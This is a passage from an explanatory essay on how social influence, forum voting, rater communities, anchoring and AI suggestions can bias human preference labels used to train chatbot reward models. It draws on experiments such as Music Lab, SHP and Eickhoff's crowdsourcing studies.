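Some rows are easy tests, however, because when the displayed share is 100%, one person choosing B counts as movement in the right direction. The crowdfunding projects with four donations were no better than those with none, so without influence the later share would have been about 50%, but it was 89%. This would count as correction under Van de Rijt's condition, which concerns only the direction in which the share moves, even though most of the error remained.

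He also went back to the original Music Lab data. For each influence world, he compared the ranking of songs by downloads with their ranking in the independent world, separately for the earlier and later half of the downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Small samples can't reach 1 even without influence, so he calculated a benchmark from equally small samples of the independent world. Averaging his eight results for each experiment gives:

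| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, influence worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Grid, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Ranked list, influence worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ranked list, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

In the grid experiment, the later downloads followed quality about as well as independent choices would have. In the ranked experiment, they came only partway to that level, and in one world the correlation with quality fell from 0.52 to 0.46. People in that world kept downloading a song that was not especially popular elsewhere more often than the favorite in all the other worlds. Van de Rijt notes that this conflicts with his claim, though it may be noise.

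He suggests that the early disagreement arose because people had too many songs to try. The first visitors sampled a few at random and often missed the best ones. Later visitors could use the counts to find them, which would mean that the counts helped to fix the errors they had caused.

Van de Rijt's claim is about the order in which songs rank, so it is consistent with Salganik and colleagues' finding that influence makes success more unequal. The better song should end up ahead in the long run, but its lead may be much larger than its quality justifies.

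### The longer experiment

Since all the earlier experiments had ended before the choices settled, van de Rijt ran a longer one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The 5,068 participants were given seven questions, each with two options. Some questions were purely matters of taste, such as choosing between two wallpapers or two pieces of music, while others, such as a visual puzzle, had a better answer. He chose pairs that were hard to decide between so that social influence would have a good chance of affecting the choices. In the control group, which did not see how many others had chosen each option, between 31% and 41% chose option A, the less popular one.

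The main group saw false starting counts of between 100 and 138 votes for A and between 7 and 9 for B, so A appeared to have about 93% of the votes. Participants' real choices then added to these counts. The first 100 people chose A about half the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and those who came later consistently preferred B. By the end, B had overtaken A on all seven questions.

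The overall results were also close to the control group's, even though the display began so lopsided. Across about 3,460 people, the share choosing A was between 34% and 43%, and only one question, about environmental ideas, showed a statistically significant difference from the control group (35.5% compared with 31.0%).

In a smaller group of 550, van de Rijt showed each participant only the choices of two earlier participants, picked at random. If both had chosen A, the participant could not choose B, and the computer recorded another A. Two of the seven questions then locked in on the worse option. He concludes that when bad options stay popular, we should suspect that people lack easy access to the alternatives, rather than that they blindly follow others.

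This restriction is stricter than anything on an ordinary forum, where readers can scroll down. But forums also hide unpopular replies to some extent, and popularity corrected itself more slowly in the ranked Music Lab experiment, where unpopular songs were only further down the page, than in the grid. A forum that sorts by votes is probably somewhere between the two cases van de Rijt tested.

### How long correction takes

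Van de Rijt cautions that correction can be slow, and that someone who can manipulate the counts may profit in the meantime. His experiment gives an idea of how slow. If 40% of people choose A and 60% choose B, B gains 20 votes on A for every 100 choices, so a false lead of 100 votes for A takes 500 choices to erase. It would take longer in practice, because the first 100 people split about evenly and hardly reduced the lead.

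The same thing happens in the example with 15% and 95% if each new group is as large as the early one and its share choosing A is halfway between 15% and A's share of all votes so far. The groups after the early one then choose A 55%, 45%, 40%, 37%, 35% and 33% of the time. A's share of the total falls below half only with the seventh group, counting the early one. Most people choose B from the third group on, but their votes first have to offset the earlier votes for A.

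In practice, items often get far fewer votes. Songs in Music Lab's influence worlds averaged 17 downloads in the grid experiment and 21 in the ranked one. Gizmodo's *How Upvote/Downvote Sites like Reddit Breed Irrational Herd Behavior* reports that the comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment received 308,515 ratings from more than 10 million views, or about three ratings per comment. So few votes leave little opportunity for correction, so the 25% increase from false upvotes is compatible with van de Rijt's recovery after thousands of choices.

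### What carries over to preference data

None of these experiments measured preference labels for chatbot answers, so applying their findings to those labels is inference. The findings apply most closely to datasets built from old forum votes, because those voters usually saw a running score and a ranked page. Paid raters who work alone and see no earlier labels are not exposed to this kind of herding.

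When raters see earlier votes, the number of labels per pair matters a lot. Suppose 15% of raters would choose answer A on their own, and the first recorded vote is a false one for A. Each later rater sees the tally so far and gives it some weight. With a weight of one half, as in van de Rijt's example, a rater's chance of choosing A is the average of 15% and A's current share. A weight of one quarter may be more realistic. In his experiment, the displayed share for A started at 93%, and about 50% of the first 100 people chose A, compared with about 37% who would have done so alone. This implies a weight of roughly a quarter.

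| Honest raters after the false vote | Average share choosing A, weight of a quarter | Average share choosing A, weight of a half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 28% | 46% |
| 20 | 21% | 33% |
| 100 | 17% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 18% |

Both columns approach the true 15%, so van de Rijt is right about the long-run result. But a developer who stops after four honest raters would still record two to three times the true support for A. These figures may be too high for very short sequences, since a rater who sees a single vote will probably give it less weight than a display of more than 100 votes.

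Stopping rules could make matters worse by ending collection before further votes begin to correct an error. Suppose a vendor stops collecting labels once the first three agree. After a false vote for A, the chance that the next two raters also choose A is about 2% if they can't see earlier votes. It rises to 13% if they give those votes a weight of a quarter, and to 33% if they give them a weight of a half.

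Visible votes can distort the margin even when the better answer wins, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the margin. If 60% of raters would prefer B independently but visible votes push this to 75%, the order is still correct, but the fitted score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.10. The reward model then learns that B is much better, although raters judging independently would only slightly prefer it. Van de Rijt's defense of the crowd does not cover this kind of error, which Salganik and colleagues found in every influence world.

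How much harm this does across a dataset depends on who votes first. If early votes are random, they will favor the longer answer on some pairs and the shorter one on others, and these errors should largely cancel out. But if the earliest voters tend to share a taste, say because the people who read new posts within minutes like short jokes, later voters will amplify that taste across many pairs.

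## How do communities of raters shape the labels?

People who vote in a cooking forum chose to read it and have probably picked up the community's idea of a good answer. They usually also see the running score, so labels built from their votes reflect both the community's taste and herding.

### How forum votes become labels

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP; Ethayarajh, Zhang and two colleagues, 2023) has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, where people ask about subjects such as baking, engineering and the law. Each record contains a question, two comments answering it, the score and posting time of each comment, and a label showing which comment voters preferred. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

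Labelling the higher-scoring comment as the better one would tend to favour earlier comments regardless of quality, because they have had longer to collect votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, since a comment that scores higher despite having had less time is probably better. They left out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because the extra time might explain the difference.

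Their documentation contradicts itself. The introduction describes the preferred comment as the later one, but under the listed selection rules, comment A beats comment B if A "was written no later than B" and has a higher score, which would keep exactly the pairs they meant to exclude. The list is almost certainly wrong, because each record also gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and they state that this number is never negative. Anyone who uses the data should still compare the timestamps, because if the list were right, every label would favor the comment that had more time to collect votes.

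### What the time rule leaves in

Posting time is only a stand-in for how many people read a comment. A late comment that gets some quick upvotes can move to the top of the page and then build a lead over an equally good older comment, because fewer readers scroll down to the older one. The pair still passes the time rule, so the dataset records a preference for the later comment that no reader had.

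Voters could also see the scores, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the labels. Citing an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave comments a false first upvote, they write that independent votes might not produce the same labels, and that a model trained on SHP may not work well where people vote without seeing a score. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure how many labels would change.

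A comment needs a score of only 2 to qualify, so a single voter can decide a pair with scores of 3 and 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues took up to 50 comments from each post, so a late comment that got a few lucky early votes and rose to the top through herding could win 49 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model would count these as 49 separate pieces of evidence, although they all depend on those few votes.

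One suggested partial remedy is to use only pairs where one score is at least twice the other, and no more than five pairs per post. In a test on the cooking forum r/AskCulinary, this made the model more accurate on most test pairs. The limit per post should help with repeated evidence. The score filter is more doubtful as a remedy for herding, because herding itself widens the gaps between scores. The accuracy gain doesn't show whether the filter reduces the effect of herding, since the test labels came from the same kind of votes.

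The time rule also creates a bias of its own. Since the preferred comment is always the later one, a model could learn to recognize late comments, for example because they correct what others have already written. It would then do well on the test pairs, which follow the same rule, without having learned much about quality. (This is a possibility that follows from the design, and the dataset's creators do not report a test of it.)

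### From Reddit to Stack Exchange

*SHP-2* extends the method to 4.8 million pairs from 70 Reddit forums and 59 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its documentation repeats the contradictory rule, but also gives an example that follows the time rule, in which the preferred answer was posted more than six hours after the other. The creators included Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, reasoning that stricter moderation there removes abuse, so a negative score probably means the answer is wrong.

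Developers used forum votes before either dataset existed. *A General Language Assistant* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described how Anthropic trained a reward model first on millions of pairs from public websites and then on a much smaller set of labels for the task at hand. The web data included 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the "better" text was the version after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

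For Stack Exchange, the researchers scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with 100 and 140 upvotes both score 7, so they never form a pair. The asker's approval counts about as much as doubling the upvotes. For Reddit, they labeled the comment with more upvotes as better. They describe no condition on posting time, so these labels probably favor early comments.

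The extra training helped large models learn from fewer task-specific labels, but two results suggest caution about what the models learned from the votes. First, the models transferred better when they learned only to label the winner of each pair good and the loser bad, instead of a full ranking. The advantage was about 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model has to unlearn the forum's ranking when the new task ranks answers differently. Second, training on the preferences alone eventually did worse than skipping the extra training. It helped consistently only when the model also learned to imitate the better answers, perhaps because a model trained on preferences alone learned superficial features such as length.

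Forum votes were still being used to train reward models in 2025. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. When they added the result to Qwen's internal RLHF process, scores on the company's own evaluations rose by 4% to 8%. It is less clear how much 2026 models depend on such votes. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

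### Does it matter which community votes?

Wang and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. They measured how often it picked the preferred or correct answer in other collections of pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the votes | Arena users' choices | Answers with a checkable result | RewardBench, a general test of reward models |
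|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange did best. Quora votes predicted arena users' preferences better than Reddit votes did, but Reddit votes did better on RewardBench. A developer who chooses between Quora and Reddit is therefore also choosing whose judgment the reward model resembles.

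Surprisingly, votes on mathematical answers predicted general preferences about as well as votes from the whole network, so subject matter probably doesn't explain much of Stack Exchange's lead. Differences in the sites' rules, voting habits, score displays or readership might explain it, but the comparison can't separate these.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found much poorer transfer within Reddit. They warn that a model trained on r/AskCulinary will do badly on the car forum r/askcarguys. But their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and r/AskCulinary supplied only about 46,000 training pairs, so the two results may not conflict. Poor transfer may also reflect missing knowledge rather than different tastes, because a model that has read only about cooking may not know enough about cars. To separate taste from knowledge, researchers would need two communities to vote on the same answers.

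If tastes do differ between forums, the mix of forums affects the labels. The two cooking forums, r/AskCulinary and r/AskBaking, supply 25% of SHP's pairs, while r/AskSocialScience supplies less than 1%. SHP's creators also note that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries.

### Crowdworkers talk to each other

*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) showed that paid workers on open platforms contact each other outside those platforms. These raters look more independent because, on a site like Amazon Mechanical Turk, each worker takes a small task from a public list and completes it without any contact with other workers through the site. The study covered Mechanical Turk and three other platforms between 2013 and 2015, using 1,364 survey responses and 118 interviews in India.

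Much of the contact among workers was about pay and finding work. Friends phoned one another when a good task appeared and asked which employers they could trust. But some people worked on tasks together. One married couple passed tasks back and forth on a Microsoft platform, and the wife took those that involved judging search results. Another worker had her sons help sort search terms. In such cases, the employer would see one account and assume that one person had made the judgments.

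About 10% of surveyed workers said that when they didn't understand a task's instructions, they typically asked on a forum or turned to a friend or relative who did similar work. This needn't harm the labels, because a worker who learns only what the question means can still answer it independently. Being told the answer would remove that independence, but Gray and colleagues did not measure how often workers got each kind of help. They warned that correlated answers can distort a majority vote, and proposed separating tasks that allow collaboration from tasks that need independent answers, which in their view include producing training data for machine learning.

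Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map these contacts across Mechanical Turk. They paid workers $1 to choose a nickname, exchange it with workers they knew and record the links. The 10,354 who took part were probably most of the active workers at the time, and 1,389 of them (13.4%) had at least one link. Half of those had only one or two, but one person had 321. About 90% of the links involved contact through forums.

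These figures suggest that a random sample of the whole workforce would contain almost no direct contacts. The workers reported 5,268 links out of about 53.6 million possible pairs, so a randomly chosen team of five would contain a linked pair about one time in 1,000. A team of five recruited from the linked users of one forum, TurkerNation, would contain a linked pair perhaps a quarter to a third of the time, because 3.7% of the possible pairs in that group knew each other.

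Tasks also spread through forums without the employer's help. In an earlier mapping task by Gray and colleagues, 41% of the 4,856 responses came from people who had found the task on a forum, and 36% from people who had searched Mechanical Turk. Yin and colleagues found that linked workers tended to arrive first, so they may make up a larger share of the workers on a small task that fills quickly than on a large one.

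Selecting workers for quality can also raise the share who are linked to other workers. Amazon gives some workers "Masters" status, which employers treat as a sign of good work. In the survey by Yin and colleagues, 11.4% of linked workers had this status, compared with 6.9% of the rest. An employer who hired only Masters would therefore raise the share of linked workers from about 13% to 20%. Linked workers also tended to share a country and prefer similar tasks, so they may have had similar habits even if they never discussed an answer.

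The true network may well have been denser, because workers had to report their own links and some probably didn't. A link shows only that two people talked. The researchers caution that talking about the content of a task could bias the results, but they did not compare the answers of linked and unlinked workers. Both studies are about ten years old and predate chatbot training. They are good evidence against assuming that remote workers are strangers, but they don't provide a correlation to use in the formula for the effective number of raters.

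### How developers train their raters

Professional raters at a vendor are in closer contact from the start. According to Lambert, a typical contract might run for six weeks, and the buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down what the buyer wants. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches and hopes that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. The labels the buyer keeps therefore come mostly from raters who have already adjusted to the buyer. Lambert lists the effect of the raters' workplace on the data as an open question.

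Papers describe quite different ways of choosing and guiding raters. Coyne recounts that in a 2019 project, OpenAI's researchers gave raters about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons as examples. For InstructGPT, the researchers compared applicants' rankings with their own, graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, applied the 75% agreement cutoff, and answered questions in the shared chat room.

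For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and removed only a few, for very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checks. Coyne argues that the researchers' Slack channel for hard cases worked against this aim by mixing their judgments with the raters' own, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

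### Learning a standard or copying a taste

Shared instruction can help raters interpret vague guidelines in the same way. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, her own view or the standards of her community. He suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why raters often disagree. If one rater penalizes a blunt answer because she thinks the company would, and another rewards it because he likes it, they are answering different questions. A short explanation in a chat room would fix that, and the resulting agreement would improve the labels.

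But the same explanation could also pass on the preferences of whoever gives it. A researcher who likes cautious answers might resolve ten hard cases in favor of caution, and raters might then favor caution in thousands of others. Pay adds to the pressure to conform. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, found that workers often report hiding their own views because employers may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions. The review covers annotation in general, so it doesn't show how common this is among chatbot raters.

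In one study in the review, students and members of a Chicago community labeled the same kind of Twitter posts, and the community members marked more of them as aggressive. If the developer had hired only students and trained them together, the students might have agreed almost perfectly and still overlooked posts that worried the community members.

Copying the researchers' taste becomes a problem when a developer presents the labels as the public's view or as evidence about which answers are correct.

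Agreement within a single team can't distinguish the two readings, because it should rise in both cases. A better test would randomly assign raters to several teams with the same written instructions, have different people calibrate each team, and then give everyone the same new pairs to judge. The figures below are invented to show the pattern:

| | Agreement within a team | Agreement between teams |
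|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 65% | 65% |
| After, if raters learned a common standard | 80% | 80% |
| After, if each team learned its leader's taste | 80% | 65% |

The teams might still share a bias from the written instructions or from leaders with similar backgrounds. The test should therefore include some questions with answers that experts can check, and some pairs that members of the intended public have judged independently. If calibration teaches the intended standard, raters should become more accurate on the checkable questions, and raters meant to represent the public should not move away from the public's choices on the pairs. Another group with written instructions but no chat channel would show how much the discussion contributes.

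Nobody seems to have published such a test for preference labels. Coyne (2026) calls for empirical work on how the design of the process affects raters' judgments.

The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on forum votes and tested how well the models predicted three other sets of labels. One set came from arena users, another from GPT-4, and the third, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, from trained raters who followed specific guidelines and whose work had to pass consensus-based checks. Adjusting for length and for formatting such as lists and bold text changed the results substantially for the arena and GPT-4 labels but hardly at all for HelpSteer2.

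That fits the idea that good guidelines teach raters to look past style. But style can't be the main reason that training on more forum votes didn't make the models better at predicting the HelpSteer2 labels, since adjusting for style made so little difference. The trained raters apparently differ from forum voters in some other way, which could be the standard in the guidelines, a taste the raters share, or ordinary noise in the labels. We can't tell which from this comparison, because raters weren't randomly assigned to the guidelines and the three groups judged different answers.

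A company may already have the records it needs to test whether its chat channel affects raters' votes. If a researcher settles a hard case in the channel at noon, the company can compare labels on similar pairs from before and after, using raters who never opened the message as a rough control. A shift toward the researcher's view would show that the channel affects votes. The company could then use pairs with checkable answers to test whether the channel also makes raters more accurate. The most informative cases would be those where the researcher was wrong.

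## What happens when a rater is shown someone else's answer?

In a chat channel, raters see one colleague's view of a few hard cases, but some annotation systems show them an answer on every item, such as an earlier rater's label, a running tally or an AI model's suggestion. Almost none of the experiments on this used preference labels for chatbot answers. Their raters judged search results, sentences or conversation transcripts, which is similar work because it also involves reading a text and choosing a label.

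### Invented votes and real ones

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018), Eickhoff asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages, news reports and medical papers were relevant to a search topic. Professional assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had already judged the same documents, so Eickhoff could check the workers' answers. Working alone, the workers matched the assessors about 80% of the time.

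Eickhoff then displayed a false count beside each option. For each of 300 documents, half of them relevant, workers were told how many of ten earlier workers had supposedly called it relevant, from none to all ten. The higher the count, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was. Counts between four and six had little effect. High counts raised the rate of "relevant" judgments somewhat more than low counts lowered it.

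False counts are an extreme test, so Eickhoff also showed workers the real earlier votes. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. They also agreed with the existing majority much more often than workers who judged the same documents without seeing the votes.

Eickhoff attributes the drop to early wrong votes that later workers followed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because workers also follow early votes that are right. Someone who copies a random earlier vote is right as often as the person she copies, so copying alone would leave individual accuracy at 80%, and in the cascade model accuracy rises. Perhaps workers read less carefully when they could see a tally. The stronger influence of high counts could also have lowered accuracy, because mistaken votes for "relevant" would then spread more easily than correct votes for "not relevant". If careless reading is the reason, visible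 votes do more harm than the cascade model implies, because they make each vote less accurate as well as less independent.

### A guess made too early

In another experiment, workers first saw only the topic and three nearly useless facts about the document: its age, its length and a random number Eickhoff called the "k-Index". They had to guess whether the document was relevant, and 49% of their guesses were right. Then they saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once.

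To estimate roughly how much the first guess influenced workers, suppose they kept it without thinking in some cases and judged afresh in the rest. They would have to keep it in about 44% of cases for accuracy to fall from 81% to 67%. When Eickhoff reversed the order, so that workers read the document before seeing the useless facts, accuracy did not suffer.

The anchor here was the worker's own guess, not another person's answer. Still, the result shows that people can keep a label even when they know they had almost no basis for it.

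Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, object that Eickhoff's specially built screens "must represent extreme cases". The objection is fair for the invented votes and the k-Index, but less so for the real votes, since many ordinary websites show vote counts.

Their own evidence comes from over 300,000 labels that almost 600 judges produced in routine work for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges had passed a test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage. If a judge's first label in a session was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual, in relative terms, to be "bad". After a first "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The middling label "fair" was an exception. The documents came in random order, so their quality is unlikely to explain the pattern. The effect faded after about ten labels. Anchoring therefore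 seems to persist despite training and decent working conditions, though in a milder form than in Eickhoff's two-step task.

### From labels to rankings and trained systems

Eickhoff next collected labels for 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers per pair in each condition. (The paper gives a total of 135,000 labels, but the design it describes comes to 67,500.) Eickhoff used these labels to rank search systems that research teams had entered in past competitions, and compared the result with the ranking from the experts' labels. The study also used the workers' labels to train two kinds of ranker, programs that learn from labels to put the best documents first, much as a reward model learns to score answers.

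The table averages the published results for each condition. The third column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the experts' ranking. The last two columns give a standard quality score, from 0 to 1, that is higher when a ranker places relevant documents nearer the top.

| How workers judged | Labels matching the experts | Match with the experts' ranking of systems | Decision-tree ranker | Neural ranker |
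|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 79% | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| With real earlier votes visible | 69% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| After a guess from useless facts | 63% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Visible votes lowered accuracy by 10 points here, compared with 4 in the smaller experiment. The loss ranged from 1 point on two sets of medical topics to 22 on one set of news reports, and Eickhoff does not explain this spread. Accuracy fell in all nine sets of topics, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any particular figure.

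The damage depended on the type of trained ranker. With labels from workers who could see earlier votes, the neural ranker did worse on all three collections than an old keyword formula, which needs no training and scored 0.23 on average. The decision-tree ranker still did slightly better than the formula on all three. Both trained rankers did best with the experts' labels, at 0.29 and 0.35 respectively.

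Labels that are only 69% accurate would hurt a ranker even if every mistake were independent, so this result doesn't prove that herded labels are especially harmful to a trained model. To isolate the effect of herding, Eickhoff would have needed another set of labels with the same number of mistakes scattered at random.

Another of Eickhoff's experiments matters for preference labels, although it involves no other rater. Workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They put a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the other irrelevant document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the other was a similar but worse version of it. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this effect, because in that model the choice between A and B depends only on their two scores. A developer who asks raters to rank several answers together could get a different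 result for A and B depending on what else is in the set.

### Suggestions from an AI model

Today a rater is perhaps more likely to see a language model's suggestion than a tally of votes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions with 410 annotators on a task with no single right answer. The annotators read excerpts from community discussions in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labeled each of the 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

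One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of "suggested tags", which GPT-4 had produced. A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the screen.

The human majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on the format. That range is narrow, so telling people about the AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without help, and on 38% when the themes were already highlighted.

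Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the model picks themes that people rejected or misses themes that they chose. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were identical in both cases. The score for Llama 3.1, an openly available model, also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions.

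The suggestions also changed what the annotations seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators marked only 4 excerpts in which people mentioned basing their vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest of the personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags marked 19.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. There were no expert answers to compare them with, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people had overlooked. Annotators with suggestions failed simple test questions about as often as those without, and they felt more confident. They took longer, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for the unaided group, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. For preference data, however, even a good suggestion defeats the purpose if the developer wants to know what people prefer by themselves.

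### Does it matter whether the task is subjective?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task that has right answers. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so they could control the mistakes.

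They varied three things at random, and none mattered much:

- **The first three suggestions** were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven.
- **A bonus** for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy.
- **Extra work** had a small effect. When people had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, including wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and accuracy hardly changed.

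People's attitudes toward AI predicted their accuracy better. Those who were more skeptical in a survey a week earlier caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so some other trait of the skeptics could be responsible.

The two studies do not show that people resist suggestions more on factual tasks than on subjective ones, although the results seem to fit that pattern. Schroeder and colleagues compared people who saw suggestions with people who didn't. Beck and colleagues were unable to include a group without suggestions, so they measured only the effects of a suggestion's circumstances, such as the bonus. Those effects were small, but the experiment can't show how much the suggestions themselves changed people's answers.

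Two other studies count against a simple division between fact and opinion. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labeled the stance of tweets, which requires much interpretation. The students agreed with each other more when they saw a model's suggestions, but they also rejected many of its mistakes. For example, they changed 99 of its "comment" labels to "unrelated". By contrast, in a grammar experiment, where detailed rules determine the answer, trained linguistics students followed a computer's suggestions quite strongly.

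A better explanation may be how easily the rater can check a suggestion. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the written rules about what counts as a company's emissions. All of these questions had a right answer, but the last kind required an understanding of the rules. (Some people would probably have made the same mistakes without a suggestion, so 31% isn't a pure measure of anchoring.)

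This also fits the theory of cascades, in which people with weak evidence of their own have more reason to follow others. If the theory is right, the influence of a suggested answer should vary a great deal across preference labels. It should be weaker when raters compare two solutions to an arithmetic problem, which they can check themselves, than when they compare two letters of condolence and have only their impressions to go on. To test this, a developer could use both kinds of pairs and show a randomly chosen "winner" to a random half of the raters. The difference between the two halves would directly measure the suggestion's influence on each kind of pair.

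### When a second rater reviews the first

Many projects have one person label an item and another approve or correct the label. This costs less than two separate judgments but yields less information. Suppose the reviewer approves the first label without thinking half the time and judges the item independently the other half. If both raters are equally accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the two labels provide about as much information as 1.3 independent labels.

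The grammar experiment in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) is the most careful study of such reviews. Five MIT students, who had trained for two months and then labeled sentences for five more months, marked each word's grammatical role and the word it depends on. For each of 360 sentences, one student started from scratch and a second reviewed the first student's labels. A third reviewed labels from a computer program called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed labels from another program, RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

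Berzak and colleagues then scored both programs against each set of reviewed labels:

| Labels used as the correct answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a student | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Started by Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Started by RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs did equally well when the labels came from people. When reviewers had started from one program's output, that program appeared clearly better than the other. A program's score rose even when reviewers had started from the other program's output, because the two programs shared some mistakes that the reviewers left in place.

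A fifth student then compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from, and usually preferred the one a student had started. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where the reviewer had approved something that only one program had proposed. The reviews therefore lowered the quality of the labels, even though the researchers had tried to prevent careless approval by making reviewers delete a mark beside every word they accepted. Schroeder and colleagues had no way to tell whether label quality fell in their task.

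There is less evidence on people reviewing other people's work. The second student, who reviewed the first student's work, left the full analysis unchanged for 94.8% of words. Nobody labeled the same sentences again from scratch, so the figure could mean that the first student was nearly always right or that the second followed her too readily.

According to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), people who check proposed labels for objects in photographs tend to confirm them, because most cases are clear and the checkers fall into a rhythm. To reduce and measure this bias, the researchers built a second version of the task that mixed objects of all classes, but it took people much longer.

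*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models discuss international conflicts, comes closest to preference data. Twenty annotators each reviewed ten pairs of chatbot responses with scores from an AI judge, a version of Claude. They could agree, disagree and give a reason, or say they were unsure. If they agreed, the AI's score became the human-verified label. The researchers warn that these labels favor any judge that resembles the Claude judge.

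They also looked at only the labels that annotators had corrected, and found that a different model, GLM-4.7, matched those better than Claude did. This comparison has the opposite problem, because the corrected labels are the ones where people disagreed with the earlier Claude judge, which puts Claude at a disadvantage. Neither set can show what the annotators would have chosen without seeing any scores.

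### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Raters can also rely on the same outside judgment without the developer's knowledge. Two people who have never met might paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot and submit its choice. The site would then record the chatbot's choice as two people's judgments.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program that detects AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and disabling copy and paste cut usage by about half. Summaries written with AI were of high quality but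 resembled one another. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) still describes hidden chatbot use as a problem that countermeasures reduce but do not end.

These figures are for writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. Raters who only click on the better answer would save less effort, so they may have less reason to use one, although reading two long answers is also work. None of these studies measured chatbot use for preference labels.

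Even modest chatbot use could matter, however. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of copying the same chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and is right as often as the raters are. Two raters will both copy it 9% of the time, so their errors have a correlation of 0.09. A hundred raters would then count as about 10 independent ones. If a ban halved chatbot use to 15%, the correlation would fall by three quarters, to about 0.02, because copying correlates two raters' errors only when both do it. The hundred raters would then count as about 31.

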